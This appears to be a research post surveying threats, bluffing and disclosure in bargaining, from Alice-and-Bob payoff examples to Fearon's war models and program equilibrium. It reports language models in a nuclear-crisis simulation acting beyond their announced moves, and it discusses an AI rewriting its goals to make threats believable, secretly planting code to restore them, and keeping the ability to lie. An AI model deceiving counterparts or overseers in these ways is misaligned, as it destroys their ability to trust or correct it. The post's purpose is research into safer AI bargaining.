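# Secrecy and Deception by Capable Agents That Make Threats

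## Threats, private information and what transparency means

A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless that party gives something up, where carrying out the harm would also hurt the threatener. Kidnappers, states and many animals make threats. The target usually cannot see the facts that matter most to it: how strong the threatener is, how much carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener, and whether the threatener means it. An agent's private information is what the other side does not know about its strength, resolve, commitments or plans. Economists, political scientists and biologists have theories about when agents reveal this information and when they hide it. A small group of AI researchers has since taken up the problem, because AI systems that bargain with one another might be much better than people at proving such facts, and perhaps also at faking them.

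### Alice's button

Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value money in direct proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
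| Alice makes no threat, or Bob refuses and she backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

The order of these payoffs makes this a threat. Alice does best if Bob pays and worst if she has to press the button. Bob would most like Alice to leave him alone, but he would rather pay than be ruined. Stuart Armstrong uses much the same conditions in *extortion and trade negotiations* to show how hard it is to tell extortion from trade. Baumann agrees about the payoffs, and in *Factors of extortion scenarios* he treats Alice and Bob as bargaining over how much Bob will pay her not to press the button. As far as anyone has established, the difference between extortion and trade lies in the default, which is roughly what each party would do if it were only looking after itself. The button costs Alice $500, and she has no use for it except to influence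 Bob.

That is also the weakness of her position, because pressing gains her nothing once Bob has refused. If Bob is certain that Alice cares only about money and that she is still free to choose, he refuses and she backs down. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, treats threats in general as inherently implausible, because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off.

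But Bob is rarely certain. Let *p* be the chance that Alice presses if he refuses. Paying leaves him with $9,000 for sure. Refusing leaves him with $10,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. Paying is better whenever

10,000 × (1 − *p*) < 9,000, that is, whenever *p* > 0.1.

So Bob can be 89% sure that Alice is bluffing and still do better to pay. He breaks even when the chance that she will carry out her threat equals the demand divided by the damage. If Alice asked for $10, any chance above one in a thousand would justify paying. If she asked for $9,000, he should refuse unless he thought the chance was above 90%.

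A committed threatener will carry out its threat if the target refuses. If Alice is committed, she gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so her threat is worth making if she thinks the chance of payment is above one third. A bluff is a threat from an agent that would not carry it out. In this simple version of the game, if Bob refuses, a bluffing Alice loses nothing and keeps her $10,000. (In real life, backing down would probably hurt her later by making her next threat harder to believe.) Bob therefore has good reason to pay even though he also has good reason to suspect a bluff.

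### What a threatener can hide, and how

Alice may know four things that Bob doesn't. The first is her strength, which here means how much damage the button would do. If it would destroy only $2,000, Bob should pay only if he thinks she is more likely than not to press it, and if it would destroy less than $1,000, he should never pay. The second is her resolve, which is how willing an agent is to accept the losses from carrying out its threat or resisting one. If Alice plans to threaten a hundred other people, she gains something from the $500 she loses by pressing the button, because ruining Bob makes the others more afraid of her. The third is what commitments she has already made. For example, she may have handed the button to a machine that will press it unless $1,000 arrives by noon. The fourth is her present intentions, which she can still change.

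AI systems already announce one intention and act on another, at least in simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played out nuclear crises in which each model declared an action every turn and then chose what it would actually do. Once a crisis had turned nuclear, Anthropic's model Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Unlike a bluff, this would have led a rival who believed Claude's announcements to underestimate how far it would go.

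Targets have private information too. Bob may care less about money than Alice thinks, or he may have decided never to pay. Baumann lists hiding one's values as one defence against extortion, because a threatener who doesn't know what the target cares about can't tell which threat would hurt it most.

An agent can hide any of this by keeping silent, lying or acting unpredictably. How well silence and lies work depends on what the other side can check. Statements that an agent loses nothing by making and that nobody can check are called cheap talk, and a bluffing Alice can make them as easily as a committed one. Verifiable disclosure means showing private information in a form that an agent can withhold but cannot fake. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) formalizes this. Each player is one of several possible types of agent, and at the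 start only that player knows its own type. A player may then disclose a set of types that must include its true one. If Alice's possible types are "committed" and "bluffing", a committed Alice can disclose "committed", or she can disclose "committed or bluffing", which is the same as saying nothing. A bluffing Alice can say nothing or disclose that she is bluffing.

Unpredictability works differently, because there may be nothing hidden for the target to find out. Suppose Alice builds a machine that tosses a coin if Bob refuses and presses the button if it lands heads, and she proves this to Bob. Bob now knows everything that Alice knows, but refusing still carries a 50% chance of ruin, five times the risk needed to make him pay. Most agents who act unpredictably don't publish the odds, so the target has to guess at them as well. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat believable, and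 two rely on unpredictability: leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational. The other two are binding oneself irrevocably and putting up a forfeit.

### Disclosing and being readable

An agent is transparent if others can reliably learn its private information, and opaque otherwise. It can become transparent by choosing to disclose that information, or it can be transparent because others can read it, even if it doesn't want them to.

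*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) builds a theory around this sort of involuntary leakage. In its example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued brings a large penalty, so if their plans stay secret, each firm does better to sue, whatever the other does. But each board has to discuss its plans, and plans leak. Suppose each firm believes that the other has some chance of learning about a plan to sue, and that it would sue in return. If that chance multiplied by the penalty is more than the reward, neither firm sues. With a penalty of $100 million, a reward of $5 million and a 10% chance of a leak, the expected penalty is $10 million, so neither firm sues, even though neither has chosen to disclose anything. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both gain from spying on each other.

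They also notice that if players can revise their plans after their intentions leak, it isn't clear what "intending" to do something means. The same problem applies to Alice. Bob knows what will follow a refusal if he learns that she has committed herself, but he knows much less if he learns only that she currently intends to press, since his refusal may change her mind.

Reading is seldom perfect either. A detector of bluffs has a hit rate, the share of bluffs it flags, and a false alarm rate, the share of real threats it flags as bluffs. A hit saves Bob $1,000, but he loses everything if a false alarm leads him to defy a threat that Alice means to carry out.

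Baumann reports an argument that being readable can be an advantage. Suppose an AI system can predict a human perfectly, but the human cannot predict the system. The human can then commit to a course of action and be sure that the system knows about it, which is something like having the first move. The system cannot do the same, because the human can't verify what it has committed to. If both sides can read each other's source code, Baumann sees no obvious winner. The target might firmly refuse, so that the threatener foresees this and never makes the threat. Or the threatener might firmly commit, so that the target foresees this and gives in before the threat is carried out.

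### How threats go wrong

An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out, either because the target refused or by mistake. Even if pressing the button is the outcome that Alice and Bob both like least, it can still happen, usually because one of them has misjudged the other.

Suppose that of every hundred people who threaten Bob in this way, five are committed and ninety-five are bluffing, and he can't tell them apart. Refusing costs him $500 on average and paying costs $1,000. So he refuses, quite correctly, and five times in a hundred he takes a real threat for a bluff and loses everything. In those five cases Alice ends with $9,500 and Bob with nothing, when $11,000 and $9,000 were there for the taking. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls an outcome of this kind costly conflict: all the parties would have preferred some other outcome that was available to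 them. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

The threatener can also misjudge. Suppose Alice is committed to carrying out her threat and thinks Bob is as likely to pay as not. She expects to gain $250 on average, so making the threat is reasonable given what she knows. But she doesn't know that Bob has a policy of never paying, like the one the United States has announced towards terrorists who demand ransoms. Bob refuses, so Alice gets nothing from him and destroys his money.

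If each side can see what the other is committed to, neither mistake happens. Bob pays Alice only if she is committed to her threat, and Alice doesn't threaten Bob if he never pays. But transparency would not prevent every conflict. Clifton points out that two agents may each bind themselves to a demand before knowing what the other will commit to, and if the demands are incompatible, seeing this afterwards doesn't help. Accidents can also escalate a conflict. In one game of *AI Arms and Influence*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, and the simulation's rule for accidents turned it into all-out nuclear war.

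### Why executed threats could matter for the long-term future

Bob's $10,000 matters mostly to Bob, but Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think executed threats could do far more damage. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, they ask whether groups with different moral views could bargain their way to a future that most of them would consider excellent. They see some hope in trade, but think threats remove much of it, because a good way to put pressure on people with strong moral convictions is to threaten to do what they abhor. For example, someone indifferent to animals can threaten to mistreat a great many of them to extract resources from someone who cares.

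In their illustration, carrying out the worst kind of threats uses up 1% of all resources. If bad things weigh the same as good things, the future loses two percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources could have done and one for the harm they did. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the future contains 99 points of good and 100 points of bad, which makes it worse than nothing.

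A weight of one hundred is extreme. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts the weight at about four to ten after allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. The same 1% then reduces the total by between 5 and 11 points, which is serious but far from ruinous. However, this calculation assumes that the other 99% of resources go to the best possible use, and MacAskill guesses that a civilisation that survives will achieve less than a tenth of the value it could. If the 99% yields a tenth of its potential, it produces 9.9 points of good, and at a weight of ten the executed threats cancel all of it. The danger is greater still on moral views that limit how much good a future can contain but not how much harm.

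The 1% is only an assumption for the calculation. Nobody knows what the real percentage would be, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied the subject in depth. There is little public writing on it, partly because researchers fear that spreading ideas about threats makes threats more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a group can lose most of what it owns by giving in to threats, even if nobody ever carries one out, so a world without executed threats could still be bad for people who are easy to extort.

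Another of Baumann's ideas is to reduce the harm that misjudgements cause, rather than prevent them. A designer gives an AI system a surrogate goal, so that the system minds some harmless event, such as someone simulating clouds (Clifton's example), as much as it minds harm to what it really protects. A threatener can then threaten to simulate clouds, and if the threat fails and is carried out, it only wastes some computing. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) develops ways to build this into agents that run on large language models. If the system minds both things equally, the threatener has no particular reason to choose the clouds, so a designer might also make the system slightly more resistant to threats against the real goal. But this changes how the system bargains with a threatener who ignores the surrogate goal, which the designer may not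 want. The threatener also has to believe that the surrogate goal is genuine, so this remedy still requires some transparency from the target.

### Would capable agents choose to be transparent?

Transparent agents, then, might make almost none of the errors that ruin Bob. But capable agents may not choose to be transparent. If Alice is bluffing, she benefits from Bob's ignorance. If she is committed, showing him her resolve may also reveal weaknesses that she needs to hide.

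Economists who study disclosure give reasons to think that capable agents would mostly choose to be transparent. When agents can prove their claims, the other side treats silence as a bad sign, so every type but the worst discloses, a process known as unravelling. Scholars of war, especially James Fearon, give reasons to think that private information is often worth more than transparency, since a state that overstates its strength or resolve may get better terms. According to the madman theory, seeming irrational or unpredictable makes extreme threats believable, which would give even a very capable agent a motive to stay hard to read. Biologists who study animal signals have argued that some bluffing always remains, because when most threats are real, testing every one is too risky for the target.

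## The view that capable agents would choose to be transparent

The economists' case starts with a seller who knows more than the customer. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may print the exact number on the label, print "at least six", or leave the label blank, but may not lie. A customer who reads "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a blank label means an empty box. The seller foresees this and prints the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves much the same result for a salesman with a product of unknown quality, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

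The same reasoning applies to threateners if they can prove how likely they are to carry out a threat. A committed threatener is like the seller with a full box, and a bluffer is like a seller with an empty one.

### How silence unravels

Suppose now that Alice can demand any sum, not just the original $1,000. By the same break-even rule, Bob will pay up to $5,000 if he thinks there is a 50% chance that she will press the button, and up to $10,000 if he is certain she will. The most he will pay is proportional to how likely he thinks she is to press it.

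Now suppose Alice is one of eleven equally likely types, whose chances of pressing the button after a refusal are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Alice knows her type and can prove it to Bob for free. If she stays silent, Bob bases his payment on the average chance among the types he thinks are silent.

| Step | Types still silent | Their average | What Bob pays a silent Alice | Types that gain by disclosing |
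|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 100% | 50% | $5,000 | 60% to 100% |
| 2 | 0% to 50% | 25% | $2,500 | 30%, 40% and 50% |
| 3 | 0%, 10% and 20% | 10% | $1,000 | 20% |
| 4 | 0% and 10% | 5% | $500 | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | nothing | none |

At first Bob would pay a silent Alice $5,000. The 60% type can get $6,000 by proving her type, so she and every higher type disclose. The 50% type has no reason to disclose yet, because she gets $5,000 either way. But once the five highest types have disclosed, Bob would pay a silent Alice only $2,500, so the 50% type would rather disclose too. This continues until only the 0% type is silent. Both sides can work through this reasoning before anyone acts, so the 10% type discloses immediately to get $1,000 instead of nothing.

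The process can't stop early, because in any group of silent types that are not all alike, the highest type is above the average. Milgrom's proof reaches the same conclusion without going through the steps. Every type can get at least her own figure by disclosing. If Bob's beliefs are correct on average, he pays an average of $5,000 across the eleven types, the same as if all of them disclosed. So one type could get more than her own figure only if another got less, and no type has to accept less.

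So the bluffer gets nothing, even though she has disclosed nothing. Similarly, a target who hardly minds losing money would want Alice to know it, so he would prove it, and a target who kept quiet would look like one who would pay a great deal. Hiding one's values, which Baumann lists as a defence against extortion, would then fail to protect the targets who would pay the most.

The unravelling argument is strongest when Bob always pays a little more for a slightly more credible threat. Suppose instead that Alice can demand only $1,000, as in the original example, so Bob pays whenever he puts the threat's credibility above 10%. If all eleven types stay silent, the average is 50%, so he pays. The 100% type can't get any more by disclosing, so every type can stay silent, and the bluffer collects $1,000 like the rest.

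### When unravelling stops early

The argument that every threatener will disclose how resolute it is, except perhaps the least resolute, depends on four conditions. Disclosure must require no sacrifice, and it must be impossible to fake. The target must know that the threatener could have disclosed. Every threatener, whatever its actual resolve, must want the target to think it resolute.

Suppose that proof costs Alice $2,000. The process then stops with the types from 0% to 40% still silent. Bob pays a silent Alice $2,000, and the 40% type would get $4,000 by disclosing but keep only $2,000 after paying for the proof. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, studied sellers in this position and concluded that they disclose more than is good for society, so a government should subsidise sales without disclosure. In the example, Bob pays $5,000 on average whatever the different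 types disclose, so disclosure only moves money from one type to another, and the cost of the proof is wasted. Kevin Smith of Stanford University adds, in the lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, that a firm in this position would prefer to commit to never disclosing. Jovanovic's conclusion applies to threats only if Bob always pays. If disclosure also prevents some threats from being carried out, it may be worth its cost.

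The case for transparency weakens more if some agents have no way to prove anything. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move their firm's share price without affecting its earnings. By Smith's account, some managers have no forecast and can't prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can pass for them. The same happens if a manager has information but no credible way to convey it.

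Suppose that one Alice in ten, whatever her type, can't prove anything. The silent group now always includes some highly resolute Alices, and unravelling stops with the 0%, 10% and 20% types still silent. Bob puts the chance that a silent Alice will press at about 22%, and pays her about $2,160. A bluffer gets this too, though she would get nothing if every Alice could prove her type. If half the population can't, every type up to 40% stays silent, and Bob pays a silent Alice about $4,060.

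Among AI systems, this condition may well be the first to fail. Systems built by different developers are likely to differ in how much they can prove about themselves, and an outsider may not be able to tell which could have proved more. A bluffing system could then claim that it has no means of proof.

Faked evidence weakens the argument most. If the 0% type can produce the same evidence as the 100% type, Bob can't use it to tell them apart, and he goes back to paying everyone $5,000. Milgrom also points out that the proof relies on an assumption that is easy to miss. The buyer must be able to check both what the salesman reports and his claim to have reported everything. Alice might be able to prove that a machine will press the button at noon, but not that she has no hidden switch for stopping it.

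In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A target with limited time would see only the facts that make a threat look most serious, and would have to discount the others in the same way.

Grossman's remedy for facts that are too hard to check is a warranty. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car was built but can easily see whether it breaks down, so the seller offers a warranty against breakdowns. The equivalent for a threatener is the forfeit Ellsberg described. Alice could deposit $600 with a third party and lose it if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. Pressing costs her $500, so it would be cheaper than not pressing, and Bob would only have to check the deposit. In Grossman's model, buyers suspect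 a seller who offers less than a full warranty. Bob could reasonably suspect Alice if she could post the forfeit but didn't.

Not every type always wants the other side to think it is strong. Smith describes firms that may prefer not to report strong demand for their product because the news could attract competitors. Similarly, a threatener that proves its resolve may persuade the target to arm itself or strike first. Some resolute types would then prefer that the target underestimate them, so silence is no longer a sign of weakness. Proof of resolve may also expose a weakness. For such cases, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose disclosure that depends on the other side's commitments.

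### Unravelling in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the prediction with a simple game. A sender saw a number from one to five and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for a closer guess, and senders earned more for a higher guess. If both sides reason as the theory supposes, senders with any number above one gain by showing it, and receivers guess one whenever they see no number.

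Instead, senders showed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they hadn't seen, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses.

The eleven types show how much such a mistake can cost. If Bob stops at the first step of the table and pays every silent Alice $5,000, all the types from 0% to 40% do better by staying silent. On average they would press the button one time in five, so a fair payment to them would be $2,000, and Bob pays two and a half times that.

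An ideal bargainer in Bob's position wouldn't make this error, so the receivers' failure is weak evidence about how such bargainers would behave. The senders' behaviour is better evidence, because they were right to withhold. An ideal threatener would also withhold from a credulous target, so it would be transparent only if the target reasoned well and the threatener knew it. The experiment also doesn't test whether the conditions for unravelling hold outside the laboratory, since the experimenters built them into the game. Firms, which have much more at stake, often leave information out of the contracts they must publish, and their managers sometimes refuse to answer questions on calls with investors. Smith thinks the cost of disclosure is the more likely explanation when managers who clearly have the information refuse to answer. Ideal bargainers would face such costs too.

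### The value of being believed

In the unravelling argument, each agent's type is fixed, and the agent chooses only whether to reveal it. But an agent may also be able to choose its type. Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice, as long as the other side knows about it. Schelling's legal example is a company's "right" to be sued, which is useful because people would find it hard to trust the promises of a company that nobody could sue.

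Secrecy defeats the purpose of such a commitment. If Bob knows that Alice has handed the button to a machine, he pays. If he never finds out about the machine, or hears about it but doesn't believe it exists, he sends nothing, and at noon the machine ruins him at her expense. A committed threatener therefore has a strong reason to let others inspect its commitment. Schelling also noticed that a target may be safer if messages can't reach it.

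An agent may even hand over damaging evidence about itself in order to be believed. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, or commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then expose him if he went to the police, which makes the promise credible.

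The philosopher David Gauthier extended this reasoning from single commitments to character. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two kinds of people in situations where both sides do well if they cooperate, but each would do even better by cheating. Straightforward maximizers cheat whenever it benefits them. Constrained maximizers cooperate with anyone they believe is another constrained maximizer. If everyone can tell which kind of person the others are, constrained maximizers do better, because other constrained maximizers cooperate with them. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

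How readable do they have to be? Suppose that cheating a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual cheating 1/3, and being cheated 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools one of them. Gauthier's condition for the constrained disposition to pay is then

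*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must recognise one another more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth are, they must do so more than eleven times as often. So partial readability can be enough, but agents must be much easier to read when trustworthy ones are rare.

The argument works better for promises than for threats. In a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier claimed that if it is rational to adopt an intention to retaliate, it is rational to carry it out. He drew back from this claim in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). People who keep a promise are usually better off than if they had never made it, because it won them the other side's cooperation, but someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if they had never made it, as Alice is if she presses the button. On Gauthier's later view, a rational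 agent would keep its promises but might abandon a threat that had failed. It could still bind itself mechanically, as Alice does with her machine, but it couldn't rely on its own rationality to make the threat credible.

The economist Robert Frank thought that emotions commit people to carrying out threats. In his example from *Passions within Reason* (1988), a thief covets a $200 briefcase, and the owner would lose $300 in earnings by taking the thief to court. A thief who expects the owner to consider only the money will steal it. If the thief can see that the owner would go to court out of anger, the thief leaves it alone, and the owner never has to lose the $300. This works only if others can see the disposition, and Frank argued that they partly can, because people have poor control over blushing, tone of voice and some facial muscles.

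Mimics can take advantage of this by showing the signs without having the disposition. Frank uses a small model to explain how honest people and mimics can coexist. Two honest partners get 4 each, and two mimics get 2 each. When a mimic meets an honest partner, the mimic gets 6 and the partner gets 0. An honest person can give up 1 to inspect a potential partner closely enough to tell whether they are honest.

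Honest people who inspect always end up with each other and get 3 after the cost of inspecting. Those who trust whoever they meet average 4 times the share of honest people in the population, which also comes to 3 when that share is 75%. Below 75%, honest people do better by inspecting, so the cheats are left with one another, get only 2, and become rarer. Above 75%, honest people stop inspecting, and the cheats average more than 5 and become more common. The population therefore settles at about three honest people to every cheat. Committed threateners and bluffers might coexist in the same way, with targets checking carefully only when bluffs are common. Frank's argument therefore supports the claim that agents with a valuable disposition want others to see it, but it predicts a society that is only partly transparent.

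Targets have at least as much to gain from being readable. As before, if Alice is committed to carrying out her threat, she should make it only if she thinks the chance that Bob will pay is above one third. Bob is therefore safe from her if he is the kind of person who ignores threats and she can read him well enough to be more than two thirds sure that he will refuse. If she is bluffing, she may still threaten him, but she will gain nothing. Ignoring threats costs Bob money only if someone who means to carry out a threat makes one anyway, for instance because she committed herself before she learned what he was like.

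### Machines that others can read

Schelling's bargainers had to rely on contracts and Frank's on facial expressions, but a computer program could show the other side the code that determines what it will do. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what this makes possible. DiGiovanni and Clifton call his work an extreme example of the power of transparency and commitment.

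The two firms from Halpern and Pass are deciding whether to sue each other. If their plans stay secret, both sue, and both end up $95 million worse off. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose instead that each firm must hand the decision to a program that can read the other program's source code before it chooses. Both firms submit a program that does not sue if the other program's code is identical to its own, and sues otherwise.

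The two programs compare their code, find that it matches, and neither sues. If one firm submitted a program with different code, the other firm's program would sue. The best the deviating firm could then do is sue as well, which would leave it $95 million worse off instead of breaking even. Neither firm can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is an equilibrium, and it doesn't depend on goodwill, reputation or a court.

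The same method can make threats succeed. Suppose Alice's program leaves the button alone if Bob's program pays her $9,000, and otherwise presses it. Bob's program pays $9,000 if it is facing exactly that program, and otherwise pays nothing. Bob ends with $1,000. If he alone switches to a program that refuses to pay, he ends with nothing, so he has no reason to switch, and neither does Alice. But it is also an equilibrium for Bob to submit a program that never pays and Alice to submit one that never presses the button, so readable code makes commitments believable without determining who gives way.

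Tennenholtz's programs are also fragile. If one firm's programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match and both firms sue, even though both programs were meant to cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld's robust program equilibrium (2019) avoids this by having programs respond to what the other program does. In the simplest version, a program cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. The small chance of cooperating without simulating keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this approach to agents with private information, and regard it as an upper bound on how well such agents could cooperate. All these results assume that the code each side reads is the code that will run, which a developer can't prove just by sending a file.

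Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an AI system that can rewrite itself might change its own goals in order to bargain and threaten better. It would do this by changing its utility function, the rule that scores every outcome by how much the system wants it. The change could serve the system's original goals, even though one would expect it to protect its utility function because a future self with different goals will pursue different things. Suppose Alice is an AI system that cares only about money. She rewrites her goals so that punishing a refusal is worth $600 to her. Pressing the button still costs $500, so she would now want to press it after a refusal. Bob sees the change and pays, which leaves her $1,000 better off by her original standard.

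Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may have reason to change its goals rather than pretend to, because others respond to the goals themselves, as far as they can see them. They name three conditions that would account for most such changes: the system expects that changing its goals will serve its present ones better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. A system powerful enough not to need anyone's cooperation would have no reason to change its goals in this way.

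Targets can use the same technique. A system could rewrite itself to hate giving in to blackmail and let potential blackmailers see the change. But blackmail is hard to define. Miller and colleagues give the example of a barista who won't hand over a latte without $3.95. A system that refused every demand of the form "pay or else" couldn't buy the coffee. It might also want to stay free to bribe some enemies into becoming allies.

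The ability to change one's goals also makes reputation a weaker basis for trust. People often keep their word because breaking it would ruin their reputation. An AI system that had publicly broken a promise could rewrite itself to be honest and show everyone the new code, so it would have less to lose by breaking its word. Others would foresee this and put less weight on its record. They would want to inspect its goals instead, and Miller and colleagues expect many systems to adopt goals that are easy for others to verify. For example, a group of systems might agree to let a trusted program examine their code and report only their goals. Systems that tried to hide their goals would still reveal some of them through their actions, unless they acted at random or against their own interests.

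Miller and colleagues recognise that a system would do better still if others believed it had changed when it hadn't. It might plant a virus that later restored its original goals, and might not even remember doing so. Other systems would therefore demand evidence that is hard to fake. The paper is an argument from game theory, without a formal model or an experiment, so it gives a reason to want such evidence but doesn't establish that anyone could produce it.

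Suppose AI systems could make their character readable to others. Miller and colleagues compare this ability to a spell that everyone can recognise and that compels whoever casts it to tell the truth. People who declined to cast it before a first date or a criminal trial would look dishonest, although nobody would have thought so if the spell had never existed. This is unravelling applied to an agent's character, and it would put pressure on AI systems to become readable whether or not they wanted to.

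Yet they also describe a case in which a system would do well to keep its ability to lie, even if everyone knew that it could. An AI system has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroys it if he knows it is weak, and only raids the fields around it if he is unsure. If the system can't lie, it announces that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so an attacker who hears nothing knows that the castle is weak, and it is destroyed half the time. If the system can lie, the attacker doesn't believe anything it says and always raids the fields. The system is better off able to lie whenever a raid is less than half as bad for it as losing the castle.

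The two cases differ in when the agent chooses. People on trial already know whether they are guilty when they decide whether to cast the spell, so refusing looks like an admission. The system in the castle chooses before it knows whether the castle is strong, so the attacker learns nothing about the castle's strength if the system keeps its ability to lie. Similarly, if an AI system or its developer decides how readable the system will be before knowing what it will have to hide, the system could stay opaque without giving others grounds to infer that it is weak.

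## The view that private information is worth more than transparency

Unlike the system in the castle, most agents in a dispute already know how strong and resolute they are. Scholars of war argue that such agents often gain by hiding or exaggerating their strength and resolve, and that some carry out their threats as a result. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) set aside the wars that leaders start out of anger or bias and asked how two perfectly rational states could end up fighting. His argument is relevant to very capable agents because better reasoning alone wouldn't remove the causes he identifies.

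War is puzzling because it wastes things both sides want. In Fearon's illustration, two people are bargaining over $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then both prefer any settlement that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

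They could miss this range if they disagreed about who would win. If each is certain of victory, both expect fighting to be worth $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy them. But two rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, each knows something the other doesn't. They could find the range by sharing what they know. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance doesn't explain a war unless we can also say what stops the two sides from sharing what they know. He answers that each gets better terms by seeming stronger, or more willing to fight, than it is.

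### One offer to an opponent of unknown resolve

Two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. Each would win a war half the time. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.10, so war is worth 0.40 to A. It would reduce B's payoff by either 0.05 or 0.35, and only B knows which. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. In effect, B is threatening war unless A offers enough, and A has to guess how much that is.

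Fighting is worth 0.45 to a low-cost B, so it accepts 0.45 or more. It is worth only 0.15 to a high-cost B, which therefore accepts 0.15. A can play safe by offering 0.45, which either B accepts, and keep 0.55. Or it can gamble by offering 0.15. A high-cost B accepts this and leaves A with 0.85, but a low-cost B fights and A gets 0.40. If *q* is the chance that B's cost is high, the gamble gives A an average of

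0.85*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*) = 0.40 + 0.45*q*,

which is more than 0.55 whenever *q* is above one third.

| | 20% chance that B's cost is high | 60% chance that B's cost is high |
|---|---|---|
| A's best offer | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Chance of war | none | 40% |
| What a low-cost B gets | 0.45 | 0.45, by fighting |
| What a high-cost B gets | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| What A gets on average | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| What A would get if it knew B's cost | 0.61 | 0.73 |

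At 60%, war follows 40% of the time, even though A has reasoned correctly and both sides would have preferred an even split to war. Fearon proves more generally that if B's cost can lie anywhere in a range and A's own cost of war is low enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

Secrecy is worth 0.30 to a high-cost B, but only if A thinks a high cost is unlikely enough that it makes the safe offer, which either kind of B would accept. If A thinks a high cost is 60% likely, each kind of B gets only what it would have got if A had known its cost, and A loses 0.06 on average, because a war that destroys 0.15 happens 40% of the time. With more than two possible costs, secrecy can benefit one kind of B and lead to war with another. If B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.20 or 0.35, A does best to offer 0.30. The B with the lowest cost then fights, and the B with the highest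 cost gets twice what it would have settled for.

A low-cost B could prevent the war by proving its cost, and unravelling would then expose the high-cost B. But the low-cost B gains nothing from proving it, because A never offers it more than war is worth to it. It ends with 0.45 either way, so even a tiny cost of proof would keep it silent. This result depends on A making the only offer. If the two sides instead shared equally what they saved by not fighting, a low-cost B that A recognised would get 0.525, so it would want A to know its cost.

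### Why B can't simply say so

Suppose A offered 0.45 to any B that claimed a low cost and 0.15 to any that didn't. Every high-cost B would make the claim, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that if B has only cheap talk, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. The proof doesn't cover equilibria in which A chooses between demands at random, which Fearon suspected don't exist but couldn't rule out.

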